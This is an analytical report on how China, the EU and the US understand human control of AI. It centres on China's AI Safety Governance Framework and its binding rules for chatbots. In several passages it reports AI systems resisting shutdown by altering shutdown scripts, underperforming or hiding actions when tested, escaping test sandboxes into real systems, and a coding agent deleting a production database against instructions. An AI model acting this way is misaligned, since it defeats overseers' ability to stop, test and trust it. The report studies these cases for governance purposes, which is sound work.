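# How China, the European Union and the United States understand control of AI, and what it means for cooperation

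## What governments mean when they say AI must stay under control

Since about 2023, governments have written laws, standards and declarations that aim to keep artificial intelligence (AI) under human control. The United States, China and the European Union matter most for the most capable systems. American and Chinese companies build nearly all of these systems, and the European Union passed the first comprehensive binding law on AI. Officials in all three say, in nearly the same words, that AI should be safe, that someone should be accountable for it, and that people should stay in charge.

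The rules behind those words differ considerably. The EU's AI Act treats a high-risk AI system as a product whose maker must show that it meets requirements before selling it. Chinese regulators focus on companies that offer AI services to the public and on what those services generate. US federal policy has relied mainly on guidance for managing risk, and several states have passed their own laws.

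Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, tried to measure the gap by mapping which terms appear within fifteen words of each other more often than chance would predict in each jurisdiction's official texts from 2023 to 2025. In the EU's texts, the term most closely associated with "safety" is health, and the internal market is also among the top five. In the American texts, the tightest associations are with robustness and reliability, both engineering terms. The Chinese equivalent, 安全 (*anquan*), is most closely associated with stability, and its top five include testing and filing, which means registration with the authorities. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three jurisdictions use the same vocabulary to govern different objects, and that coordination fails because they lack a common object, even where their values agree.

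Counts of neighbouring words cannot establish what governments believe or fear about AI. A law about product certification will mention certificates, and a collection that includes China's rules on generative services will have "generated content" among its central terms, whatever the drafters believed about AI. Two governments with the same fear can also regulate different things. The American texts include Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, so they partly reflect a policy that no longer exists. The counts do support the narrower conclusion that an official who reads "safe" or "under control" in another government's document cannot assume the words refer to the same things as they do at home.

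### Four relations

Control is a relation: somebody controls something. Policy language tends to leave the somebody out, and at least four pairs can fill the gap.

- An operator controls a system: a hospital technician presses stop and the diagnostic software halts.
- A state controls developers and content: a regulator makes a chatbot company register its service and label what it generates.
- A nation controls its supply of technology: its data centres keep growing after a foreign government bans the export of chips.
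- Humanity controls AI as a whole: no AI system can carry on against the wishes of everyone who might stop it.

A country can have one of these kinds of control without the others. It could make every chip it needs and still have no way to halt an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks over many steps with software tools and little human direction. A European hospital may be able to stop an AI system whenever it needs to, yet lose access if the American supplier withdraws it. State control is harder to interpret because a legal power to order a model offline would serve a regulator who feared a runaway system and a censor who disliked its answers equally well. A foreign government cannot tell from the wording of the power alone which purpose it is meant to serve.

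### The Chinese vocabulary

可控 (*kekong*) means "controllable" and, like the English word, does not specify who has control. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a German research institute, noted that it may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She was writing in the *Forum* of DigiChina, a Stanford University project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy.

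A single speech can use "control" in more than one of these senses. In April 2025 China's leader, Xi Jinping, addressed the Politburo, the Communist Party's inner leadership, on AI. According to Xinhua's official account, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), he called for basic AI hardware and software that are 自主可控, roughly "independent and controllable". He also called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". The first call addresses the danger of relying on foreign suppliers, while the second addresses dangers from AI itself and from how people use it.

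The phrase 安全可控 (*anquan kekong*, "secure and controllable") is older than the current worry about AI. Graham Webster, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told a US congressional commission that Chinese media had singled out eight American firms with a deep presence in China's networks, and that security-minded analysts and officials spoke of "secure and controllable" systems by contrast. Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance increased the concern. In 2017 the phrase appeared in draft rules for reviewing the cybersecurity of products. The lawyer Yan Luo, in *Cybersecurity Review Takes Shape in China*, pointed out that it included "possible harms to national security and the public interest", which could cover a great deal. A national standard for rating how 安全可控 a product is, officially titled in English *Controllability evaluation index for security of information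 technology products* (2018), has parts for general-purpose computers and office suites, where the worry was not that software would escape its users' control.

Chinese officials now use the same phrase for AI. In a 2026 speech that also urged technological self-reliance, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said that AI must remain "safe and controllable" and under human control, according to Digital Watch's *China pushes AI self-reliance while expanding global cooperation*. Translators tend to write "secure and controllable" when the subject is office software and "safe and controllable" when it is AI. As a result, English readers see two ideas, one about trade and one about runaway machines, in what Chinese officials see as a familiar phrase applied to a new subject.

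自主可控 (*zizhu kekong*) is the term for technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers. MERICS translates it as "independent and controllable"; others write "indigenous and controllable". The translations differ over 自主, which joins the characters for "self" and "master". DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2022) gives "indigenous" as the usual translation of 自主 in the slogan 自主创新 ("indigenous innovation"), and "independent" as an occasional one. "Indigenous" describes where a technology comes from, whereas 自主 concerns who has authority over it. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding describes a narrow reading, in which the aim is to depend less on foreign suppliers, and a broad one that includes imported technology adapted by Chinese firms. He quotes the policy scholar Liu Xielin: "We don't say that 'indigenous' means developed by China alone." Xi's own position, as summarized in Brookings' *China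 as a "Cyber Great Power"* (2021), was that China should adopt foreign technology only if it is "controllable", so a foreign product could in principle qualify. 自主 is also the ordinary Chinese word for "autonomous", as in autonomous weapons, where it refers to the machine's independence rather than the nation's.

失控 (*shikong*), "losing control", can also describe a car skidding on ice. Of the four terms, it is the closest to what Western researchers worry about. Arcesati identified Xi's speech to the World AI Conference in July 2026 as the first time he is known to have used the term specifically about AI. She took him to mean AI systems that misbehave, and thought it unclear whether China's leaders share the technical worry about systems with goals of their own. An essay published the day before the speech in the party's main theory journal leaned towards a broader idea of human control,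 which includes preserving human judgement and power.

The Chinese word 安全 (anquan) means both safety and security. Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, proposes that Chinese engineers keep 安全 for safety and use another word, 安保, for security. He borrows a test in which safety concerns the harm a system may do to its surroundings, and security concerns the harm its surroundings may do to the system. In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, signalling a shift towards national security and criminal misuse. The old and new names are identical in Chinese if both "safety" and "security" are translated as 安全, the standard word for each.

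Zhao's best example is a self-driving car whose makers claim to have dealt with every hazard they identified. An attacker gets past the signature check on a remote update and changes the car's perception threshold. This security breach invalidates the safety claim. If the review file describes it only as a 安全 problem, the reviewers may ask whether the list of hazards was complete and never ask who might attack. Zhao does not suggest that Chinese engineers are unaware of the difference between safety and security, only that they have to work out which is meant from context each time, because 安全 covers both. Foreign readers of Chinese AI policy have to do the same with less context.

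### How researchers define losing control

Researchers writing in English mostly use "loss of control" to mean humanity losing control of AI, but they disagree about at what point control is lost. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the concept "poorly defined to date". The loosest definition includes even a chatbot bypassing one of its own guardrails.

The closest thing to a common reference is the *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). More than thirty countries and international organisations, including China and the EU but not the United States, nominated members of its advisory panel. The panel gave technical advice without endorsing any policy, so the report's definition of loss of control commits no government. That definition covers scenarios in which nobody any longer controls one or more general-purpose AI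 systems, and in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", which did not separate these two cases. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its scheme for emergency response on the distinction. It matters because responders can still act when regaining control is extremely costly, but when it is impossible the outcome depends on what people did beforehand.

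Bengio and colleagues deliberately define loss of control narrowly. They distinguish it from the unintended behaviour of present systems, and say that a system must be capable of undermining control, must tend to do so, and must have been deployed where it has the opportunity. They also consider only "active" loss of control, in which systems work against oversight. This excludes the "passive" kind, in which people hand over so many decisions to such fast or opaque systems that supervision lapses without any resistance from the systems.

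In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) divide loss of control into three grades instead of setting a single threshold. They work at Apollo Research, which tests advanced models for deceptive behaviour. They drew forty loss-of-control scenarios from 130 works, but only twelve were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. They derived the grades by rating these twelve on severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun). A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult and perhaps very expensive to contain, but containment is possible. Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction. They set the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4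 billion in damage, a threshold for national-level events adapted from a 2011 US government risk assessment.

The grades are useful, but the evidence for them is thin. Stix and colleagues had no separate data on persistence, so they used the same economic estimate for both axes of their chart, which therefore shows only one measurement. The least costly of their twelve scenarios costs about $30 billion, so none falls in the lowest grade, where nearly every incident to date would belong. The middle grade ranges from a costly regional blackout to a world war. The boundaries between grades are best treated as rough guides to intuition, which is how Stix and colleagues present them.

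*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) objects that nearly everyone in this debate defines loss of control without first defining control. It defines being in control as being able to set goals that one could plausibly attain, and then reliably attain them. This requires a continuing ability to choose and revise goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to cope with obstacles, and subordinate parts that work toward the same goals. An individual, a company, a government or humanity can have control in this sense, and one of them may keep it while another loses it. People and institutions can also lose control without any AI system gaining it, as when a court is so swamped with AI-generated false evidence that it can no longer try cases.

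The definition is so broad that it sets no threshold for loss of control. Chin and colleagues accept that loss of control in their sense has long existed, and they leave whoever sets a goal to judge what counts as "reliably". Legislators could not base a reporting duty on this definition, but diplomats might find it more useful because they would have to ask whose control is at stake.

Two cases show how much the definitions differ. In the first, mentioned by Stix and colleagues, a coding system wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. Under the definition of Bengio and colleagues, this is not a loss of control, because people regained it easily. On the Apollo scale it is a deviation, and for Chin and colleagues the company lost control at a low level but kept it at higher ones. In the second case, a hypothetical one, a country's officials come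 to approve whatever an AI system recommends over twenty years, until none of them could do the work unaided. Bengio and colleagues leave this out of their chapter on loss of control because they consider it passive, and Stix and colleagues exclude such disempowerment as too uncertain. For Chin and colleagues it is a central case, and it is close to what the Chinese party essay described. A definition based on severity or persistence excludes this case for as long as nothing breaks, while one based on who can still set goals covers it, along with much else.

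### Overriding, stopping and rebuilding

Even a single operator can have different levels of control over a single system. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, which *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) reprints, the person who oversees a high-risk system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. Neither power extends to the model's development. A loan officer who overturns a refusal changes the outcome for one customer, and if she halts the system, the bank goes back to doing the work by hand. In both cases, the flaw that led to the refusal remains until someone with the ability to retrain or replace the model does so. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models does cover changes to the model. Its definition of loss of control, which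 *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, includes losing the ability to "modify" a model as well as to direct it or shut it down.

A stop button also stops only one installation. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so nobody has a button that stops every copy.

The stock phrase "human in the loop" makes these depths even harder to tell apart. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to three fields. In aviation the human is there to prevent accidents, in weapons policy to authorise grave actions, and in machine learning to give feedback for training. A government that promises a human in the loop may be promising any of these. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) distinguishes three roles. A person in the loop takes part in each decision, a person on the loop watches and can step in, and a person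 in command decides whether and how to use the system.

People who have the power to override an AI don't always use it. Bengio and colleagues report a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help. Participants were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. This is why Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, argue that authority to operate a system is not enough. The human must also understand how the system reaches its decisions, have effective means of intervening, and be traceable as a responsible party. Both work at Chinese universities, and their chapter draws on European philosophical work about weapons. EU policymakers would find nothing unusual in their account of control, so the differences between governments are not simply a matter of language or culture.

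### Five questions for each case

Comparing laws, standards and speeches on control means asking the same five questions of each: who controls, what they control, by what means, against which danger, and how binding the rule is. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which is binding law, a person assigned to oversee a single high-risk system can override or stop it to prevent harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. Xi Jinping's call for 自主可控 ("independent and controllable") hardware and software differs on all five points. It asks the nation to control a supply chain through research, subsidies and state purchasing, to guard against a foreign government cutting China off. The call is not enforceable in court, though few Chinese officials would treat it as optional.

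## China's AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026

The AI Safety Governance Framework is China's most detailed official account of how AI could slip out of human control. A standards committee issued it in September 2024 and has revised it each September since. The first version described loss of control (失控) as a future possibility. The third version, published on 14 September 2026, cites reports of models that refused to shut down and broke out of test environments. It is less clear whether China's leaders share the drafters' worry, and specialists interpret the evidence differently.

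### Who writes it, and what force it has

The committee is National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which writes many of China's technical standards for AI. It works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), China's leading regulator for AI and online services. For version 3.0, it brought together research institutes, companies and specialist bodies, including the CAC's data and technology support centre, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) points out that the acknowledgements of version 2.0 included Alibaba and Huawei, so companies that would have to obey any later rules helped to write the document.

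Companies are not legally required to follow the framework, but regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise AI products, according to Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law. His interview is excerpted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Sheehan and Singer compared version 2.0 to the voluntary risk management framework of the US standards agency, NIST, but expected China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster. They had some evidence for this. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 released a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and ten days after version 2.0 it invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks.

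A company that ignores the framework breaks no law, but parts of the framework may well later become standards. The parts that had become standards by October 2025 dealt with labelling AI-generated content, a long-standing concern of the Communist Party. They give little indication of how quickly the passages on loss of control will become standards.

The framework is better evidence of what Chinese officials intend to do at home if it is meant mainly for domestic use than if it is mainly a diplomatic gesture. Sheehan and Singer judged version 2.0 to be mostly for domestic use, because it fed directly into Chinese standards and because the CAC launched it at a national cybersecurity week instead of waiting a week for the UN General Assembly. The CAC launched version 3.0 at the same annual event, in Jinan. All three versions come with an official English translation, which suggests that TC260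 also wants foreign readers. Version 3.0 offers foreign governments more than the earlier versions did, since one of its principles promotes the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China has founded in Shanghai.

### Versions 1.0 and 2.0

In 2024, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* put promoting AI first, and its opening principles include an instruction to "prioritize the innovative development of AI". The framework also covered the risk of losing control of AI. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), its drafters could not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control.

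Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation that tracks Chinese policy in the field, described the document in *AI Safety in China #17* as China's first AI safety governance framework, with "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks". The newsletter Geopolitechs was less positive in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, describing version 1.0 as more like a declaration of goals. Both descriptions fit. Few official documents anywhere had mentioned AI seizing power by 2024, but the framework's phrase "cannot rule out" is about the weakest way to acknowledge a risk.

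Version 2.0, released in September 2025, extended the scenario to include a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, after which AI would acquire resources, replicate and seek power. It also added a governance principle, 可信应用、防范失控, or "trustworthy application and preventing loss of control". Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, quoted by China Daily (2025), called this a "major leap" in the logic of governance, because the core aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. In a commentary published on the CAC's website, he wrote that the framework guards national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. Western papers on loss of control normally mention only humanity's survival.

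TC260 also began to describe how people would keep control of AI. According to Sheehan and Singer, a new appendix on the principles of trustworthy AI listed loss of control first. It called for human control at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision, and suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Such switches cannot stop copies of a model that other people are running, which matters in China because developers there release many of their best models with open weights. Version 2.0 discussed open models at length and warned that criminals could use them to train malicious ones. Its main countermeasure, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying, was to assess more carefully how flaws spread from base models to the products built on them.

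### What version 3.0 says about control

The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and that it already shows a self-accelerating tendency, in which models optimise and recursively improve themselves. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. The danger is that capabilities might grow faster than anyone can test them. The preface calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of AI development will exceed what humans can foresee and control.

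Version 2.0 treated the leap in intelligence as hypothetical, but in this preface the drafters say the acceleration has begun. English readers can easily miss the difference. The summary attached to Thorbecke's newspaper column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) mentions a warning that AI "may show" such a trend, but the Chinese verb, 已显现出, means that the trend has already appeared. The preface offers no measurement to support this claim and does not explain how anyone would notice that the limit of human control was near.

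Development remains the "first priority" in the statement of principles, as in 2024. The framework also calls for studying shared international norms for catastrophic AI risks. The fifth principle keeps its title from version 2.0 and lists agents running out of control as a leading risk. Laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response are to "ensure that AI always remains under human control", but the sentence does not specify which humans.

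The framework sorts risks into three groups. The first, inherent risks (内生), covers flaws in models, algorithms, data and computing infrastructure. One of these flaws is poor alignment. Alignment is the training meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, and the framework says that a model without enough of it will not properly learn its safety rules. The framework also criticises closed models because the developer alone designs the safety mechanisms, and outsiders cannot easily audit them. Anyone can remove the safety mechanisms from an open model, and no developer can repair every copy.

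Another entry in this group describes models that depart from expected behaviour. To finish a task, a model may break rules, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive the people testing it, hide what it can do or refuse a user's instructions. A boxed note gives three cases from industry reports:

- Some models, told to shut down, altered or disabled the shutdown script and went on working.
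- Some recognised that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a better evaluation.
- Some exploited flaws in a test environment to raise their scores, broke out of it and intruded into real systems outside.

The drafters conclude that such behaviour makes it harder for people to control a model, interrupt it and trust its safety tests. They name no company, but the third case resembles an incident mentioned by The Straits Times, in which escaped OpenAI agents broke into the model repository Hugging Face in July 2026. Chinese models have done similar things. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past a testing sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute.

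This entry is the clearest change since 2024. Version 1.0 discussed AI obtaining outside resources on its own as part of a future in which AI might become self-aware. Version 3.0 treats unauthorised acquisition of resources as a defect that a model may show during an ordinary task, and doesn't attribute it to self-awareness. Engineers can test for such a defect, which was hardly possible with the older scenario.

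The inherent group also contains two quite different ideas of control. Several entries concern models that produce illegal information, which involves the state's control of content. Another entry concerns China's control of its supplies, and accuses certain countries of using technological monopolies and export controls to cut off chips, software and services. The framework lists this as an AI safety risk a few pages after it discusses models that resist shutdown. A foreign official who proposed to discuss "inherent AI risks" with a Chinese counterpart could therefore find export controls on the agenda.

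**Application risks.** The second group of risks covers what happens when people use or misuse AI, and it begins with agents. The framework lists four kinds of agent risk: identity and permissions, reasoning and planning, the use of tools, and memory. For example, an agent that pays a company's invoices could, if its permissions were too broad, move money that it only needed to report on. It might also misread an instruction or receive false bank details from a tool that someone had tampered with, and a corrupted memory could make it repeat the mistake the next month. Most of these risks are familiar from computer security, but they are harder to manage because the agent chooses its own steps.

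TC260 had done the preparatory work in a 90-page report on agents, summarised in Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The report identified eleven threats, most of them near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools. It also recommended limits on an agent's autonomy and ways to intervene in a running system.

The framework addresses robots and other "embodied" AI separately, including the danger that one out-of-control machine triggers failures across a whole group. Wen, the law scholar, saw the decision to single out agents and robots as a sign of structural change. He argued that people in the internet era carried real-world behaviour into virtual space, and that what agents do in virtual space now has physical effects.

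The most striking entry in this group concerns cyberattacks. An agent pursuing a legitimate goal may overstep its rules, form an intention to attack by itself and carry the attack out, which in serious cases could cause a large-scale incident without warning. Researchers who write in English about loss of control would recognise this risk, since they have long argued that a system can do great damage while pursuing a harmless goal. Such an attack would meet their stricter definitions only if regaining control were then extremely costly or impossible.

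The third group, secondary risks (衍生), covers effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics. It also includes the possibility that AI escapes human control altogether, so loss of control appears in all three groups, as a model defect, as a failure of agents and robots, and as a danger to humanity. The official English text uses both "secondary" and "derivative" for 衍生, so readers of the English may think they are separate categories.

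The technical countermeasures are divided into the same three groups, but the groups get unequal space. In the Chinese text, the countermeasures for application risks take up about three pages, while those for secondary risks take up about one, which also covers the other social harms. The framework gives much more advice on preventing a badly configured agent than on preventing AI that nobody can control. The whole field has the same imbalance, so it would be odd to fault TC260 for it.

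The framework relies heavily on testing. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun, of a cyberspace research institute that helped to write the framework, described three layers of testing: companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators make spot checks. Wang Zhiwei, a technical official at the CAC's data and technology support centre, said in the same report that China still urgently needs regular professional testing for contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and of the strength of safety guardrails. His comment implies that the layer on which the others depend is incomplete. In addition, a model that detects a test and behaves differently can pass all three layers (see the boxed note).

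Under the AI Safety Governance Framework, companies carry the main responsibility and should build safety into every stage from design to withdrawal from service, while government departments write the rules, improve standards and monitor. A set of guidelines addresses four groups: model developers, those who build and deploy applications, those who operate them, and users. The framework also promotes regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try out new products and make mistakes under supervision. It calls these sandboxes 可控 ("controllable"), meaning that a regulator keeps the experiment within limits. Elsewhere in the document, the same word describes AI that stays safe, or a model that an operator can stop.

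The first of the three appendices sets out the risk-grading scheme that version 2.0 introduced. The grade depends on how and where people apply a system, how capable the system is and how widely it is used. Higher grades should bring stricter measures. A museum's chatbot would presumably rank low on all three criteria, and an agent that balances a provincial power grid would rank high on at least two. The second appendix, a risk management framework for agents, runs to nine pages, nearly twice the length of the other two together. The third, on the principles of trustworthy AI, keeps its title from version 2.0.

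### Xi Jinping's statements in 2026

Technical bodies and their advisers wrote the framework, but a Chinese company or ministry will pay more attention to the party leader, Xi Jinping. Xi warned about loss of control at a Politburo study session in January 2026, during a discussion of future technologies in general, according to Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS in DigiChina's forum. Outsiders see only summaries of these sessions. His July speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai was public, and Arcesati says it contained his first known use of the term specifically for AI.

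He said there that because AI is advancing so fast, people must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", in the English version quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that campaigns for international limits on advanced AI, compiled its memo to show that China wants to coordinate, and so left out statements that suggest otherwise. He repeated that AI must stay under human control during his visit to Washington in September.

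In his Shanghai speech, Xi asked for laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response, to strengthen the line of security, prevent abuse and malicious use, and always keep AI under human control. He had already called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response in April 2025, but without mentioning loss of control. The fifth principle of version 3.0, published eight weeks after the Shanghai speech, contains the same items as that speech in the same order, so the drafters evidently took the sentence from it. Chinese officials routinely reuse a leader's wording, so the repetition shows that they noticed the sentence but doesn't show that they will spend money on it.

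When Xi distinguished "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险) in Shanghai, his speechwriters were probably borrowing, in turn, from the framework's official categories. The two terms match two of its three headings, and the drafters had introduced the secondary heading in 2025. Arcesati took the phrase as a possible clue that Xi worries about safety flaws in the design of models. But the inherent category in version 3.0 ranges from deceptive models to biased algorithms and foreign export controls, so we cannot tell from the phrase alone which of these he had in mind.

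### How deep the concern runs

Version 3.0 partly answers Arcesati's doubt about whether China's leaders share the technical worry about alignment. The official document plainly describes models that disable shutdown scripts or hide their abilities from testers, which are central examples in alignment research. Its drafters had understood the technical argument by September 2026, but it is unclear whether the Politburo had.

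Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, took a more positive view in DigiChina's forum. She observed that safety used to come at the bottom of leaders' remarks or as one item in a list of governance topics. In Shanghai, Xi gave it a prominent place, and he had given it more substantial attention a few days earlier at a national science and technology conference. She called this a "subtle but meaningful posture shift" and tied it to the progress of Chinese models. In her view, while the models lagged, officials could treat the safety of foundation models as a distant problem and regulate applications. Now that the models are approaching the frontier, she reasoned, a country that wants to lead has to engage with other countries' worries.

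Lu and Arcesati can both be right, because Lu describes a change in what leaders say, while Arcesati asks what they believe. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic. Her explanation doesn't require Chinese leaders to fear losing control of AI, since a government seeking influence abroad has reason to sound responsible. The speeches are therefore weak evidence of what leaders privately believe, but they may still affect policy. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expected stricter testing before release as a result. She also noted that Xi reaffirmed China's commitment to open-source AI in the same speech, despite the safety concerns.

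The most explicit official ranking of loss-of-control risk comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank. It predates version 3.0, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported its method. CAICT weighs a risk's severity, likelihood and technological maturity. Risks that are severe, likely and already present in current systems get high priority. Data leaks from chatbots in some industries get medium priority because they are likely but not very severe. Loss of control and self-awareness in artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans across most tasks) are ranked "medium-low" because they would be very severe but are unlikely in the near term and technologically immature. CAICT added that these risks deserve long-term monitoring.

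The ranking is weaker evidence of indifference than it looks. If maturity means how developed the underlying technology is, CAICT's method marks a future danger down twice, because a capability that doesn't yet exist scores low on both likelihood and maturity. The ranking also concerns systems that may come later, while version 3.0 reports misbehaviour by existing systems. Under CAICT's criteria, a model that breaks into outside computers during a test already meets the condition of occurring in current systems, and it would belong near the top if its consequences were serious enough.

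CAICT's other work suggests some wavering. Its 2025 report on AI safety governance listed failures of value alignment among the "unknown risks" of fast-improving models, according to *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* in ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding's newsletter of translations. Ding has also followed CAICT's safety benchmark, whose first edition, in April 2024, tested models for an "appeal for power" and an "inclination for anti-humanity". The update for early 2025 reported only on hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* noted that China's first national standards on AI security also concentrated on current harms. These examples all predate version 3.0, but they show that a concern can appear in a framework without reaching the tests and standards that companies face. There was some movement in May 2026,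 when the CAC, in joint guidelines, named "operational loss of control" as a risk of agents and asked developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour.

Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, argues that the party's more immediate fear is a threat to political security. Channing Lee works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank concerned with technological competition with China. Her main evidence is an essay that China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, published the day before version 3.0 appeared. Chen listed six categories of AI risk, beginning with political security, and warned that a convincing fake of a senior leader could spread quickly and cause unrest. His remedies included stronger party leadership and domestic technology, with no slowing of development. Lee says that researchers who study frontier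 risks have far less authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies, and that Chinese developers usually have more reason to fear breaking binding content rules than crossing a future capability threshold.

Chen's essay shows the priorities of a security minister, who would probably put political security first in any case. It is weaker evidence of the priorities of Xi or the CAC. Lee's stronger evidence concerns the pace of development. When American AI leaders called in September for slower frontier development, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". Beijing has so far responded to its concern about loss of control with guidance, monitoring and speeches, but has shown no willingness to hold models back. This is consistent with believing that the danger is real but manageable, which is roughly how CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping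 human control* (2026) described Chinese policymakers' view.

Lee also asks whose control Xi means by "human control". Sheehan and Singer had suggested an answer a year earlier, when they wrote that AI escaping human control would escape the party's control too. The distinction between human and party control hardly matters for a system that nobody can stop, because the party has as much reason as anyone to prevent it. It does matter when someone uses an open-weight model on a private computer to produce political material that the censors would remove, because the model is then fully under its owner's control but outside the party's.

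## China's binding rules for AI services

Chinese law requires a company that offers a chatbot to the public to assess it, file it with the regulator and keep illegal content out of its answers. These duties are far firmer than the guidance on loss of control, but they mostly concern what the model generates rather than what it might do by itself.

### One chatbot, from training to launch

China's main regulation for AI services, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. It exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. It would therefore not apply to a model that broke out of a test environment before launch.

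When the company launches its chatbot, the law treats it as the producer of whatever the chatbot generates. Article 4 requires the company to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and bars content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. The article also covers discrimination, intellectual property and privacy. Under Article 17, providers of services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must also undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. A general-purpose chatbot would probably fall into that category.

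The details of the assessment are in a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud were among the organisations that drafted it. It is formally a recommended standard, but its drafters wrote it to support filing, and according to the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, a model must meet the regulator's standards before it can legally launch. The Hangzhou company would work through roughly these steps:

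1. It samples each source of training data and rejects any source in which more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy".
2. It filters the data, then checks at least 4,000 items of each type by hand. At least 96 percent must be clean.
3. It writes at least 2,000 test questions, which it updates every month, and a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which it updates every week.
4. It puts at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions to the model. At least 90 percent of the answers must be free of the risks on the standard's list.
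5. It runs two further tests of at least 300 questions each. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it ought to answer.

The questions that the model should answer include some about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". To pass, a company's chatbot therefore has to discuss these subjects acceptably rather than stay silent on politics.

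The company's duties continue after launch. If the chatbot produces illegal content, the company must stop generating it, remove it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities. It must also act against users who use the service to break the law, and report them. Inspectors may ask the company to explain its training data and algorithms. Penalties under the Interim Measures range from warnings to suspension of the service, and other laws add their own.

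### What the test counts

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups and sets a minimum number of test questions for each risk. The minimum for each group is the number of risks in it multiplied by the minimum per risk.

| Group of risks | Number of risks | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of socialist core values | 8 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 100 |
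| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services | 2 | 40 |
| Total | 31 | 1,130 |

The company may distribute the other 870 questions as it likes. Socialist core values account for at least a fifth of the full bank of 2,000 and about 35 percent of the fixed quotas. That group includes terrorism, pornography and false information, so not all of it is political in the narrow sense. Only three of its eight risks are plainly about protecting the state: subversion, harm to national security or image, and separatism or threats to stability. Together, these three need at least 150 questions. Discrimination has the largest quota of any group.

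None of the 31 risks concerns a model that deceives its testers, resists shutdown or exceeds its instructions. The last group, which covers wrong and useless answers, comes closest to addressing the model's own behaviour. Elsewhere the standard requires companies to look for backdoors (hidden triggers that change how a model behaves), keep training and live systems separate, and prepare emergency measures. These requirements would help an operator stay in control, although their stated purpose is ordinary security.

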